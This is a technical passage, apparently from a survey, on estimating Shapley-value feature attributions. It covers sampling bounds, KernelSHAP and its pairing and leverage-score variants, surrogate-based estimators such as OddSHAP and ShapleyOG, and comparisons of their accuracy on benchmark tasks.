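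$$\frac{2\Gamma}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{1}{\delta}$$

orders keep a given player's estimate from falling below $(1-\varepsilon)\phi_i$, except with probability $\delta$. In monotone submodular and supermodular games $\Gamma$ is at most $n$, so the bound grows like $n$ instead of $n^2$.

For 50 inputs and an error of 10%, the older formula requires 980,000 orders. The newer one requires about 53,000 to protect all 50 scores against underestimation with a total failure probability of 1/4. Using the corresponding Chernoff bound to protect against overestimation too raises this to about 90,000. For general monotone games with 50 players, $\Gamma$ can be as large as $3 \times 10^{15}$.

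$\Gamma$ can also be much smaller than $n$. In the game where cities share the income from the roads between them, each city's Shapley value is half of its largest contribution, so $\Gamma = 2$ however many cities there are. Chan and colleagues extend this to games in which groups of up to $k$ players create positive joint effects, where $\Gamma$ is at most $k$.

In the breast-cancer experiment, Catav and colleagues averaged over 32,768 orders of 50 genes. If the genes have diminishing returns, as the lack of synergies suggests, the bound limits underestimation to about 13% for all genes at once, with probability at least 3/4. The bound doesn't cover errors in the trained models, which can make a submodular game appear not to be submodular.

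Submodularity can also reduce the number of samples needed to make the absolute error small. Lupia and colleagues use a bound from Maleki and others in which the number of samples is proportional to the square of the range of an input's contributions. In a submodular game, this range is the solo value minus the leave-one-out value. If these are 0.5 and 0.4, then 185 samples put the estimate within 0.01 of the Shapley value with 95% confidence. An analyst who knows only that the contributions lie between 0 and 1 would need 18,445. Lupia and colleagues used their lower bounds to turn absolute errors into relative ones, and scored the researchers at Sapienza University of Rome to within 5%, with 99% probability, in hours.

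The relative guarantees depend on monotonicity as well as on growing or diminishing returns. Liben-Nowell and colleagues start from a monotone supermodular game in which every player has a Shapley value of 1, then subtract 1 from each coalition's value for every member. The game is still supermodular, but all the Shapley values are now 0. A small change to the value of one hidden coalition makes them nonzero, and, as before, no algorithm can reliably detect that change with polynomially many queries.

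Subtracting each player's solo value from every coalition it belongs to makes any supermodular game monotone, and the guarantee then applies to each player's Shapley value minus its solo value. For a submodular game, one can subtract leave-one-out values instead. The randomness is also necessary, because even in monotone supermodular games, no deterministic method that makes polynomially many queries can guarantee a relative error as small as $1/(2n)$.

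Universal predictive power, one of the value functions used for importance scores, is always monotone. A model's output for a single example usually isn't, because some inputs raise it and others lower it. The relative guarantees are therefore more useful for explaining data than for explaining predictions. But explaining data requires training a new model for each new coalition, and 53,000 orders of 50 inputs can require up to 2.6 million models.

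### Curvature, and coalitions that nobody can choose

Curvature measures how far returns diminish. A monotone submodular value function has curvature $\kappa$ if every input's leave-one-out value is at least $1 - \kappa$ times its solo value. Each input adds the same amount to every coalition when $\kappa = 0$, but may add nothing once the others are present when $\kappa = 1$. An input's Shapley value lies between $1 - \kappa$ and 1 times its solo value, so for $\kappa = 0.2$ the solo value overestimates the Shapley value by at most 25%. If we know that the value function is submodular, we can compute the smallest valid $\kappa$ from only the solo and leave-one-out values.

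Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii (2017), in *Statistical Cost Sharing*, use curvature for a harder problem, in which the analyst can't choose the coalitions. A phone maker may want to divide battery use among apps but have records only of the combinations that people happened to run. Balkanski and colleagues see a similar problem with neural networks, which one can evaluate on any subset of inputs but whose outputs on unusual examples may be misleading.

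Suppose the recorded coalitions are a uniform random sample of all coalitions. The average value of those with input $i$, minus the average value of those without it, then estimates the Banzhaf value $\beta_i$. Nearly all of these coalitions contain about half the inputs, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every size. Diminishing returns make the average contribution at least about $\beta_i$ for smaller coalitions and at most about $\beta_i$ for larger ones, and curvature limits both differences to a factor of $1 - \kappa$. For many inputs, this gives approximately

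$$\left(1 - \frac{\kappa}{2}\right)\beta_i \;\le\; \phi_i \;\le\; \frac{2-\kappa}{2(1-\kappa)}\,\beta_i.$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$, the Shapley value is between 0.75 and 1.5 times the Banzhaf value. Multiplying $\beta_i$ by a suitable constant, here 1.06, balances the possible overestimate and underestimate, and gives an estimate within a factor of $\sqrt{1-\kappa}$, or 0.71, of the Shapley value in either direction. Balkanski and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a better factor from polynomially many uniform samples.

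When $\kappa = 1$, no constant-factor approximation is possible. Suppose 100 players are divided into two equal halves. A coalition earns 1 if it includes anyone from the first half, plus 100 if it includes anyone from the second, so a mixed coalition earns 101. Each player has a Shapley value of 0.02 in the first half and 2 in the second. But a random coalition almost certainly contains members of both halves, since the chance of missing one is about $2 \times 10^{-15}$. The recorded values are therefore almost certainly all 101, and an analyst can't tell from them which half is more valuable. An analyst who could choose the coalitions would only have to test each player alone.

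The value of a new random coalition is easy to predict in this game because it is almost always 101. Accurate predictions for typical coalitions therefore don't guarantee accurate Shapley values, and the sample must also cover small and large coalitions. If the records contained every coalition size equally often, polynomially many of them would be enough to estimate the Shapley values.

Balkanski and colleagues also propose a replacement for the Shapley value that can be computed from any set of records. It divides the value of each recorded coalition equally among its members and averages the results. It satisfies its own versions of Shapley's four axioms, but its null player axiom covers only players who never appear in the records. An app that uses no power would still be assigned an equal share of the power used whenever it runs alongside others.

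## Estimation by sampling and weighted regression

Most models have none of the structure that allows exact computation, and nobody can tell in advance whether an ordinary neural network has diminishing returns. But the Shapley value is an average, so one can estimate it from a sample. The estimators below treat the model as a black box and require only the values of the coalitions that each method selects.

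### Sampling joining orders

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value directly. It adds the inputs to the empty coalition one at a time in random order, credits each input with the change in $v$ when it joins, and averages the credits over $m$ such orders. The estimates are unbiased, and they always sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ because the credits in each order do.

If an input's marginal contributions all lie in an interval of width $r$, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of $m$ of them is far from its expected value:

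$$P\left(|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\right).$$

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, set the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure chance $\delta$ and solve for $m$. With $r = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 738 orders for one input. To cover all $n$ inputs at once, allow each a failure chance of $\delta/n$:

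$$m \ge \frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

For 20 inputs, this is about 1,340 orders. All the inputs can share the same orders, because their failure probabilities add up to at most $\delta$ even if the errors are dependent. Each order takes 20 queries, plus a single query for the empty coalition that all orders share. The total is about 27,000 queries, compared with 1,048,576 to evaluate every coalition.

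The number of orders grows with the logarithm of $n$ and the inverse square of the allowed error. For 20 inputs and an error of 0.005, the formula requires 134,000 orders, or 2.7 million queries, which is more than the $2^{20}$ (about 1.05 million) needed to evaluate every coalition.

Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, where contributions lie at the two ends of their range. If their standard deviation $\sigma$ is known, Chebyshev's inequality gives a sample size of $\sigma^2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ orders. With $\sigma = 0.1$, this is only 80 orders for one input. For all 20 inputs it is 1,600, more than under Hoeffding's inequality, because Chebyshev's sample size grows with $1/\delta$ and Hoeffding's grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$.

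An earlier method, based on the central limit theorem, would use only 16 orders for that one input. Maleki and colleagues object that the theorem holds only as the number of samples goes to infinity and does not bound the error at 16. Suppose there are 100 exact copies of an informative input, so that each copy adds 1 if it joins first and 0 otherwise. Each copy's true score is 0.01, and the standard deviation of its contribution is almost exactly 0.1. In 16 orders, a given copy has a 15% chance of joining first at least once. Its estimate is then at least 1/16, which is off by more than 0.05, so the chance of failure is 15% instead of the intended 5%.

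A query can also take many model evaluations, because interventional and conditional value functions average over replacement values for the absent inputs. With 100 background examples per coalition, 27,000 queries require 2.7 million evaluations. For interventional scores, drawing a single new background example for each order reduces this to one evaluation per query and keeps the estimates right on average, but $r$ must then cover the contributions for every individual background example.

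### Stratified sampling

In a random order, the number of inputs already present when a given input joins varies by chance. Stratified sampling removes this source of variation by estimating the average contribution for each coalition size separately, then averaging the $n$ results. Suppose each of 20 inputs adds $k/19$ to any coalition of size $k$. The contributions range from 0 to 1, so the formula for random orders still gives 738 samples per input, but one contribution from each size gives the exact score. If contributions vary as much within each size as they do overall, stratifying gains nothing.

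Let $r_k$ be the range of an input's contributions to coalitions of size $k$. If we divide the samples among the sizes in proportion to $r_k$, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same formula as before, with the average of the $r_k$ in place of $r$. If the ranges rise evenly from 0.05 to 1 over the 20 sizes, their average is 0.525, and about 370 contributions per input are enough, rather than 1,340. The total number of queries falls by less, from 27,000 to about 15,000, because a contribution to a separately drawn coalition takes two queries, while a joining order needs only about one per contribution.

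Maleki and colleagues study games of this kind, where the ranges grow with coalition size. The last step of their published bound drops a factor of about $\sqrt n$, so the bound overstates the gain, but the calculation above doesn't use that step. Their rule for dividing the samples also wastes some of them. With 1,000 samples and 20 inputs, it assigns 80 to the coalition of all the other inputs, where one would be enough because there is only one such coalition.

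Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, evaluate the smallest and largest coalitions exactly. For 20 inputs this takes 42 queries: the empty and full coalitions, the 20 single inputs, and the 20 coalitions that leave out one input. For the remaining sizes, their method estimates the average values of coalitions with and without input $i$ and subtracts the second from the first, so one query can contribute to every input's score. The drawback is that each average can vary much more than the difference between them.

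### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method from Lundberg and Lee's paper, also uses each query for every input, but it does so through a regression. It approximates the value of each coalition by $v(\emptyset)$ plus a fixed number $x_i$ for each member, and chooses these numbers to minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} k(|S|)\left(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} x_i\right)^2, \qquad k(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)},$$

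subject to $\sum_i x_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. With four inputs, the weights are 0.25 for coalitions of size 1 or 3 and 0.125 for those of size 2. For the empty and full coalitions the formula gives an infinite weight, which Sarpong and Commey interpret as a requirement that the fit be exact there. The constraint and the constant $v(\emptyset)$ ensure this. Some software uses a very large weight instead, such as a million, according to Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*.

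The minimising numbers are exactly the Shapley values, whatever $v$ is. To see why, take two inputs $i$ and $j$, and move a tiny amount from $x_j$ to $x_i$. The total stays the same, so at the minimum this move must leave the weighted error unchanged to first order. It affects only coalitions that contain one of the two inputs but not the other. Matching each coalition $T \cup \{i\}$ with $T \cup \{j\}$, where $T$ contains neither, gives

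$$\sum_{T} k(|T|+1)\left[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) - (x_i - x_j)\right] = 0.$$

So $x_i - x_j$ is a weighted average of the differences $v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})$. Subtracting the Shapley formula for $j$ from the one for $i$ gives an average of the same differences, where a coalition $T$ of size $t$ has the weight

$$w_t + w_{t+1} = \frac{t!\,(n-2-t)!}{(n-1)!}.$$

These weights are proportional to $k(t+1)$ and sum to 1, so the two averages are equal. All differences between scores therefore agree, and the totals agree too, so the scores are equal.

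In $10AB + 4C$, for example, $T$ is either empty or $\{B\}$ when we compare $A$ with $C$, and the two cases have equal weight. The differences are $0 - 4$ and $10 - 4$, which average 1. This matches the difference between the Shapley values, which are 5 for $A$ and 4 for $C$. The additive formula fits this game badly, since it predicts 5 for $\{A\}$, which is worth 0, but its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

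### What sampling does to the regression

Solving the full regression requires all $2^n$ coalition values, so KernelSHAP solves it on a sample of coalitions. It draws a coalition size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(n-s))$, then draws a coalition of that size at random. The solution is a ratio of two random quantities computed from the same sample, so it can have a small bias. Olsen and Jullum cite a proof that the bias vanishes as the sample grows, and experiments that found no bias even with a modest number of coalitions.

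An unbiased version replaces one of the random quantities with its known value over all coalitions, but it is usually less accurate. In *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) trace this to what each version's error depends on. The regression's error depends only on the part of $v$ that the additive formula leaves unexplained. If $v$ is additive, the regression is therefore exact once the sampled coalitions determine the coefficients, while the unbiased estimates generally still vary from sample to sample.

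Drawing the same coalition more than once adds avoidable variance. A coalition drawn three times counts three times in the regression, although the second and third draws provide no new information. Olsen and Jullum replace these random counts with fixed weights that depend on coalition size. Their best method needed 5% to 50% fewer coalition values than the SHAP library to reach the same accuracy.

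### Paired sampling

A simple change to the sampling improves KernelSHAP much more: whenever it draws a coalition $S$, it also evaluates the complement $N \setminus S$. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which stays the same when a coalition is swapped for its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign:

$$v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(N \setminus S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(N \setminus S)}{2}.$$

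Only the odd part affects the Shapley values, as Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, prove. One way to see this is to compare a joining order with its reverse. If $i$ joins the coalition $P$ in one, it joins everyone outside $P \cup \{i\}$ in the other. For an even function, its contribution in the reversed order is

$$v(N \setminus P) - v(N \setminus (P \cup \{i\})) = v(P) - v(P \cup \{i\}),$$

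which cancels its contribution in the original order. Every order has a reverse, so the even part adds 0 to every score.

The even part can still affect a regression on a random sample. Fumagalli and colleagues show that paired sampling splits the regression into two separate problems, one for each part, so errors in fitting the even part no longer affect the scores.

Pairing is especially effective for interactions between two inputs. The odd part of $10AB$ is 5 when both inputs are present, −5 when neither is, and 0 otherwise. This equals −5 plus 5 for each input present, so an additive formula fits it perfectly. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that paired KernelSHAP is exact for value functions with no interactions among more than two inputs, once the sample determines the coefficients. Pairing joining orders is also exact for pairwise interactions, because averaging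 an input's credits from one order and its reverse gives Hu and Wang's exact formula. With a three-way interaction such as $12ABC$, one pair of orders is not enough, because the odd part is not additive.

Pairing takes two queries per draw, and the second is not always useful. If $v$ is odd, the complement's value is $-v(S)$, so querying it adds no information. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) shows that, for a family of unbiased estimators, pairing always lowers the mean squared error if $v(S)\,v(N \setminus S)$ is positive on average, as it is when $v$ never changes sign, but can raise the error otherwise.

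Adalina subtracts the average of the sampled values from $v$. This leaves every marginal contribution unchanged but lowers the variance of an unbiased estimator. Simply adding pairing to Adalina makes the subtraction redundant, because pairing already removes the even component, which includes any constant.

### Leverage scores and proven guarantees

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a heuristic. In regression theory, a data point's leverage measures how strongly it can pull the fitted coefficients, and sampling in proportion to leverage comes with accuracy guarantees. Calculating leverage normally means processing every data point, here every coalition. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, by Musco and Witter, shows that this is unnecessary, because a coalition of size $s$ has a leverage of exactly

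$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}}.$$

Each of the $\binom{n}{s}$ coalitions of size $s$ has leverage $1/\binom{n}{s}$, so every size has a total leverage of 1. Leverage SHAP therefore chooses each size from 1 to $n-1$ with equal probability. With 100 inputs, KernelSHAP would take about 20% of its draws from coalitions of size 1 or 99, while Leverage SHAP would take about 2%. Leverage SHAP also samples each coalition together with its complement and avoids drawing the same coalition twice.

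Musco and Witter prove that, with enough queries, the weighted squared error of the fit is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times its minimum. For the scores themselves, this implies

$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of the vector of scores and $\gamma$ compares what the additive formula leaves unexplained with what it explains. On four datasets with 4 to 12 inputs, $\gamma$ was below 1 for at least three quarters of the examples. In a further experiment with constructed value functions, all the regression methods became less accurate as $\gamma$ rose, so the dependence on $\gamma$ seems to be real and not just a weakness of the proof.

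Chen, Seshadri and colleagues then proved the first such guarantees for KernelSHAP itself. They also studied drawing coalition sizes $s$ with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(n-s)}$, which is halfway between KernelSHAP and leverage sampling. The bound for this method is at most a constant factor worse than the one for leverage sampling, and can be better by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$. Li and colleagues showed that these probabilities give the best bound in their framework when all that is known about $v$ is that $|v| \le C$.

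| Method | Queries that are enough | What the guarantee covers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining orders | $\frac{nr^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$ | each score within $\varepsilon$ | range $r$ of the contributions |
| Leverage SHAP | proportional to $n\log\frac{n}{\delta} + \frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}$ | weighted error of the fit within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum | for the scores, also $\gamma$ |
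| KernelSHAP | proportional to $n\log n\left(\log\frac{n}{\delta} + \frac{R}{\delta\varepsilon^2}\right)$ | $\lVert\hat\phi - \phi\rVert \le \varepsilon$ | weighted error $R$ of the best additive fit |
| Unbiased regression, compromise sampling | $\frac{4nDC^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$ | $\lVert\hat\phi - \phi\rVert \le \varepsilon$ | limit $C$ on the values of coalitions |

In the last row, $D$ is about 6.2 for 20 inputs and never exceeds $\pi^2$. If $v$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, about 9,100 queries give a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05 across the 20 scores with 95% probability. That is about a third of the 27,000 queries for joining orders, but some individual scores may be off by more than 0.05.

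An analyst who knows the range of $v$ can calculate the first and last bounds in advance. The other two involve $\gamma$ or $R$, and finding these exactly takes the values of all coalitions. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that users therefore can't work out their bounds for a particular model. (None of these guarantees is relative to the size of each score, which takes extra structure such as diminishing returns.)

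### Errors at equal budgets

Musco and Witter compared the methods on boosted trees, for which TreeSHAP supplies the exact scores. The table shows the median of $\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2/\|\phi\|^2$ over 100 runs, with ten queries per input:

| Method | California (8 inputs) | Adult (12) | NHANES (79) | Communities (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, no pairing | 0.0177 | 0.0412 | 0.0380 | 0.0876 |
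| KernelSHAP with pairing | 0.0004 | 0.0016 | 0.0041 | 0.0175 |
| KernelSHAP, SHAP library | 0.0021 | 0.0049 | 0.0041 | 0.0161 |
| Joining orders, SHAP library | 0.0007 | 0.0029 | 0.0028 | 0.0170 |
| Leverage SHAP, no pairing | 0.0078 | 0.0274 | 0.0234 | 0.0509 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.0023 | 0.0092 |

Pairing matters more than the choice of sampling probabilities. On the Communities data, pairing cut KernelSHAP's error to a fifth, while leverage sampling without pairing cut it by less than half. Across all datasets and budgets where the scores were not already exact, Leverage SHAP had half the error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP. These are squared errors, so halving them brought a typical score about 30% closer to the exact value.

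The advantage of leverage sampling also depends on the model. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues found that on deeper trees, the three sets of sampling probabilities performed similarly, with leverage sampling slightly ahead. The regression estimators did better than the unbiased ones on these trees too, but they take longer to compute. Solving the regression takes a number of steps proportional to the number of queries times $n^2$, or about $10^{12}$ steps for 100,000 queries on the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

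Fumagalli and colleagues compared the methods on eight tasks, including text and image classifiers, with a larger budget of about 100 queries per input. Leverage SHAP's mean squared error was 3 to 16 times lower than that of sampling joining orders. The stratified method of Kolpaczki and colleagues beat sampling joining orders on only two of the eight tasks, and its error was about 30 times higher on a cancer dataset. OddSHAP, which fits a richer model to the odd part alone, had the best average rank.

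### Changes in ranking between runs

By default, KernelSHAP in the SHAP library queries $2n + 2{,}048$ coalitions. For up to 11 inputs, this covers every coalition, so repeated runs with the same background examples give the same ranking. With more inputs, the ranking can change with the random seed.

The Communities benchmark allows a rough estimate of how often this happens. The library's squared error there was 0.0161 with 1,010 queries. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of queries, so it should fall to about 0.007 with the default of 2,250 queries for 101 inputs. The typical error is then about 8.5% of a typical score (both as root mean squares). If the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large for all inputs, two runs will disagree about a third of the time on the order of two inputs whose true scores differ by 10% of a typical score.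 They will almost never disagree if the difference is 50%. A few dominant inputs should therefore keep their ranks between runs, but the many inputs with small scores will often change order.

Chen, Seshadri and colleagues measured how well estimated rankings agreed with exact ones on images. For handwritten digits with 64 inputs, the rankings agreed perfectly after 100,000 queries, which is 46 times the library's default. On CIFAR-10, the same number of queries is only 33 per input. Agreement improved considerably as the sample grew, but they do not report a perfect match.

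A new set of background examples can also reorder the inputs, even if the software evaluates every coalition, because the new examples change the value function. Running the software again with a different seed and different background examples tests for both effects. If the software samples joining orders, a single run also gives a standard error for the gap between two scores, which is the standard deviation of the difference between the two inputs' credits, divided by $\sqrt m$. If the gap is less than about two standard errors, the order of the two inputs could easily be due to chance.

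## Fitted surrogates and trained explainers

KernelSHAP's additive formula can't represent interactions between features, so the effects of those interactions act partly as noise when the formula is fitted to a random sample of coalitions. A richer model fitted to the same coalition values can account for some of the interactions. Its own Shapley values only have to be easy to compute, as they are for a decision tree, a product of factors or a tensor network.

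A model used in this way is called a surrogate. Its inputs are zeros and ones that indicate which members are in a coalition $S$, and it predicts $v(S)$. Once the surrogate is fitted, computing its Shapley values takes no further queries.

### Correcting a surrogate with its own errors

A surrogate $g$ rarely matches $v$ exactly, so its scores are usually biased. But the Shapley value is linear, which means that

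$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(v - g).$$

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, calculate the first term exactly and estimate the second by sampling. If the method draws $m$ coalitions and coalition $S$ has probability $q(S)$, the estimate is

$$\hat\phi_i = \phi_i(g) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{S} \frac{r_i(S)}{q(S)}\left[v(S) - g(S)\right],$$

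where the sum runs over the sampled coalitions, and $r_i(S)$ is the weight of $v(S)$ in the Shapley value of $i$: $w_{|S|-1}$ if $S$ contains $i$, and $-w_{|S|}$ if it doesn't.

Suppose a tree fitted to $v = 10AB + 4C$ splits only on $A$ and $B$, so it reproduces $10AB$ but misses $4C$. The tree's Shapley values for $A$, $B$ and $C$ are 5, 5 and 0. The leftover error is 4 for every coalition that contains $C$ and 0 for the others, so its Shapley values are 0, 0 and 4. Adding the two sets gives the correct values for $v$, which are 5, 5 and 4. Sampling gives only estimates of the error's Shapley values, but the error is smaller on average than $v$, with a mean square of 8 over the eight coalitions compared with 43.

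The correction is unbiased only if it uses coalitions that played no part in fitting the surrogate. Boosted trees fit their training data closely, so their errors there are too small to reveal the full bias. Witter and colleagues therefore split the sample into ten parts, fit ten surrogates on nine parts each, and correct each surrogate on the part left out. (If the surrogate is additive and the correction reuses its training coalitions, the correction is exactly 0 and the method reduces to Leverage SHAP.)

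Tests of Regression MSR used eight datasets with up to 101 inputs, and 40 queries per input. With boosted trees as the surrogate, the average squared error was 0.000135 of the squared length of the score vector, compared with 0.000457 for Leverage SHAP, 0.000876 for KernelSHAP and 0.00148 for joining orders. For a neural network trained on census data, the error was a thirtieth of Leverage SHAP's, but on real-estate data Leverage SHAP did slightly better. On the datasets with 30 or more inputs, the explained model was a random forest, which probably favours a tree surrogate.

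The correction needs no extra queries, but fitting ten tree ensembles made the method 2.6 to 9.9 times slower than fitting one and correcting it on its own training coalitions. The faster version's error was typically 1.8 times as large. The ten-part version is therefore worth using when queries take up most of the running time, as they do for a large network. With only about five queries per input, an uncorrected surrogate can be better. Witter and colleagues note that ProxySPEX, an uncorrected tree method designed for language models, beats KernelSHAP at such budgets, while Regression MSR with trees does worse than it.

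### OddSHAP

OddSHAP, which Fumagalli and colleagues published in February 2026, uses a surrogate that needs no separate correction. It relies on the fact that only the odd part of $v$, which changes sign when a coalition is swapped for its complement, affects the Shapley values. To isolate this part, they write $v$ as a sum of Fourier terms. The term for a set $T$ equals $+1$ if the coalition contains an even number of members of $T$, and $-1$ otherwise. Terms for sets with an odd number of members make up the odd part. If $\beta_T$ is the coefficient of $T$, then

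$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{T \ni i,\ |T| \text{ odd}} \frac{\beta_T}{|T|}.$$

In $12ABC$, each single input and the triple $\{A,B,C\}$ have a coefficient of $-1.5$. The constant and the pairs drop out because they contain an even number of inputs, so the score of $A$ is $-2(-1.5 - 0.5) = 4$, as before.

OddSHAP assumes that a few odd terms account for most of the odd part. It evaluates coalitions in complementary pairs and fits boosted trees to find the largest odd terms. It then estimates these terms and all the single-input terms by a weighted regression like KernelSHAP's. A poor choice of terms makes the estimates noisier, but they still converge to the right answer, because the regression gives exact Shapley values once it includes every coalition, whichever interaction terms it uses.

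By default, the regression has one term for every ten queries. With this setting and 10,000 queries, its squared error was at most a sixth of Leverage SHAP's on every task. Adding many more terms eventually led to overfitting. The regression's running time also grows with the cube of the number of queries, so Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of terms when there are many queries.

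The following table compares mean squared errors at about 100 queries per input, with the error of joining orders set to 1. The fixed design in the last column evaluates a predetermined set of coalitions and assumes that interactions involve at most four inputs.

| Task (number of inputs) | Leverage SHAP | Trees, uncorrected | Trees, corrected | OddSHAP | Fixed design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DistilBERT (14) | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 2.6 |
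| Real estate (15) | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Images, vision transformer (16) | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 4.4 |
| Cancer (30) | 0.29 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| Synthetic, IL60 (60) | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.01 | – |
| Synthetic, CG60 (60) | 0.18 | 2.1 | 0.54 | 0.04 | – |
| NHANES (79) | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.02 | – |
| Crime (101) | 0.28 | 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |

Correcting the fitted trees reduced their error on every task, by a factor of 1.4 to 12. Without the correction, they did worse than joining orders on three tasks, even though the models being explained on those tasks were also boosted trees. The fixed design worked very well for explaining tree models but did worse than joining orders for the two neural networks, which have substantial interactions among five or more inputs.

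### Choosing coalitions with a Gaussian process

The methods in the table choose which coalition to evaluate next without using the values already computed. ShaplEIG, an earlier method, uses those values to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of each remaining coalition and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then uses the model to choose the next coalition, but a single run could take up to 23 hours. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, November 2026) presents a much faster version.

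Its assumption is that similar coalitions have similar values. Before any queries, the covariance between the values of $S$ and $S'$ is

$$k(S,S') = \sigma_v^2 \prod_{j} e^{-1/\ell_j},$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ sets the overall scale and the product runs over the inputs that belong to only one of the two coalitions. The method learns a length $\ell_j$ for each input. If $\ell_j = 10$, adding input $j$ multiplies the covariance by 0.90, and if $\ell_j = 1$, by 0.37. An input with a short length can therefore change the value a lot. For a fixed $S'$, the covariance is a product with one factor per input, so the integral for product games gives its exact Shapley values.

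At each step, ShapleyOG evaluates the complementary pair of coalitions with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the Shapley values. It models only the odd part of $v$, which halves the number of observations, and relearns the lengths only when the number of queries reaches a power of two. On a crime dataset with 101 inputs and 2,048 queries, these and other changes cut the computing time, excluding queries, from 18 hours to less than a minute, with similar accuracy.

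Rundel and colleagues tested the method on 15 tasks with 13 to 111 inputs. On the 14 tasks that had results for all budgets from 256 to 8,192 queries, it had the lowest average error at every budget. Its average rank was between 1.3 and 1.5, compared with 2.0 to 2.6 for OddSHAP, and it needed as few as about half the queries to reach the same accuracy. It ranked first at every budget on the five tasks with more than 60 inputs. Other methods sometimes beat it on tasks with few inputs, and it is unclear why.

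Whether ShapleyOG saves time depends on how long each query takes. For the larger tasks, choosing 8,192 coalitions takes about a quarter of an hour. At 0.01 seconds per query, evaluating them takes only 82 seconds, and OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner. At 0.1 seconds or more per query, Rundel and colleagues found that ShapleyOG was on average more accurate for the same total time.

### Tensor networks shaped like the input graph

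*TN-SHAP-G*, from June 2026, explains models that classify graphs such as molecules. Its surrogate is a tensor network with one small array per node and one link per edge. Joint effects of distant nodes must pass through the links between them, and each link can take only $\chi$ different values. For 20 atoms with up to four bonds each and $\chi = 3$, the arrays contain at most 3,240 numbers, compared with 1,048,576 coalitions of atoms.

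The network's shape affects how many values each link needs. Cutting a ring-shaped molecule in two breaks two bonds, so a chain-shaped network may need $\chi^2$ values per link to represent what a ring-shaped network can represent with $\chi$. In the experiments, networks that followed the graph gave more accurate scores than chains with the same number of parameters.

On molecules from the Mutagenicity dataset with up to 20 nodes, the scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.993 with the exact Shapley values, compared with 0.45 for GraphSVX, a sampling method for graphs. Reaching a similarity of 0.95 took 10 to 100 times fewer queries than it did with joining orders. However, cosine similarity is a lenient measure. Even after the best rescaling, a similarity of 0.993 leaves a squared error of about 1.3% of the squared length of the true scores. That is a hundred times the average error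 of Regression MSR with trees, although the two methods were tested on different models.

Fitting the network can also take longer than computing exact scores with GraphSHAP-IQ, a method specific to graph neural networks. On 20 of these molecules, fitting took 198 seconds on average, compared with 12 for GraphSHAP-IQ. The tensor network matched GraphSHAP-IQ's total time only after about 20 repeated requests for scores on the same molecule, or about five with a smaller budget and a graphics processor. The tensor network's advantage is that it treats the model as a black box and needs few queries.

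### How precise an estimate can be

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many of these estimators have the same leading error. Summed over the inputs, their mean squared error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \operatorname{Var}\left[\frac{r_i(S)}{q(S)}\left(v(S) - g(S)\right)\right].$$

The formula also covers methods that don't explicitly use a surrogate. For KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP, $g$ is the best additive fit to all coalitions, and for stratified sampling, $g$ follows from how the method groups coalitions. The approximation becomes accurate once the number of queries is a sufficiently large multiple of $n\log^2 n$ for Leverage SHAP, or of $n\log^4 n$ for KernelSHAP. For $n = 100$ inputs, these expressions are about 2,100 and 45,000.

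To first order, then, an estimator that draws single coalitions independently can improve in only two ways: through a surrogate with smaller weighted errors, or through sampling probabilities that suit the errors it has. For a given surrogate, the best probabilities are proportional to

$$|v(S) - g(S)|\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i r_i(S)^2}.$$

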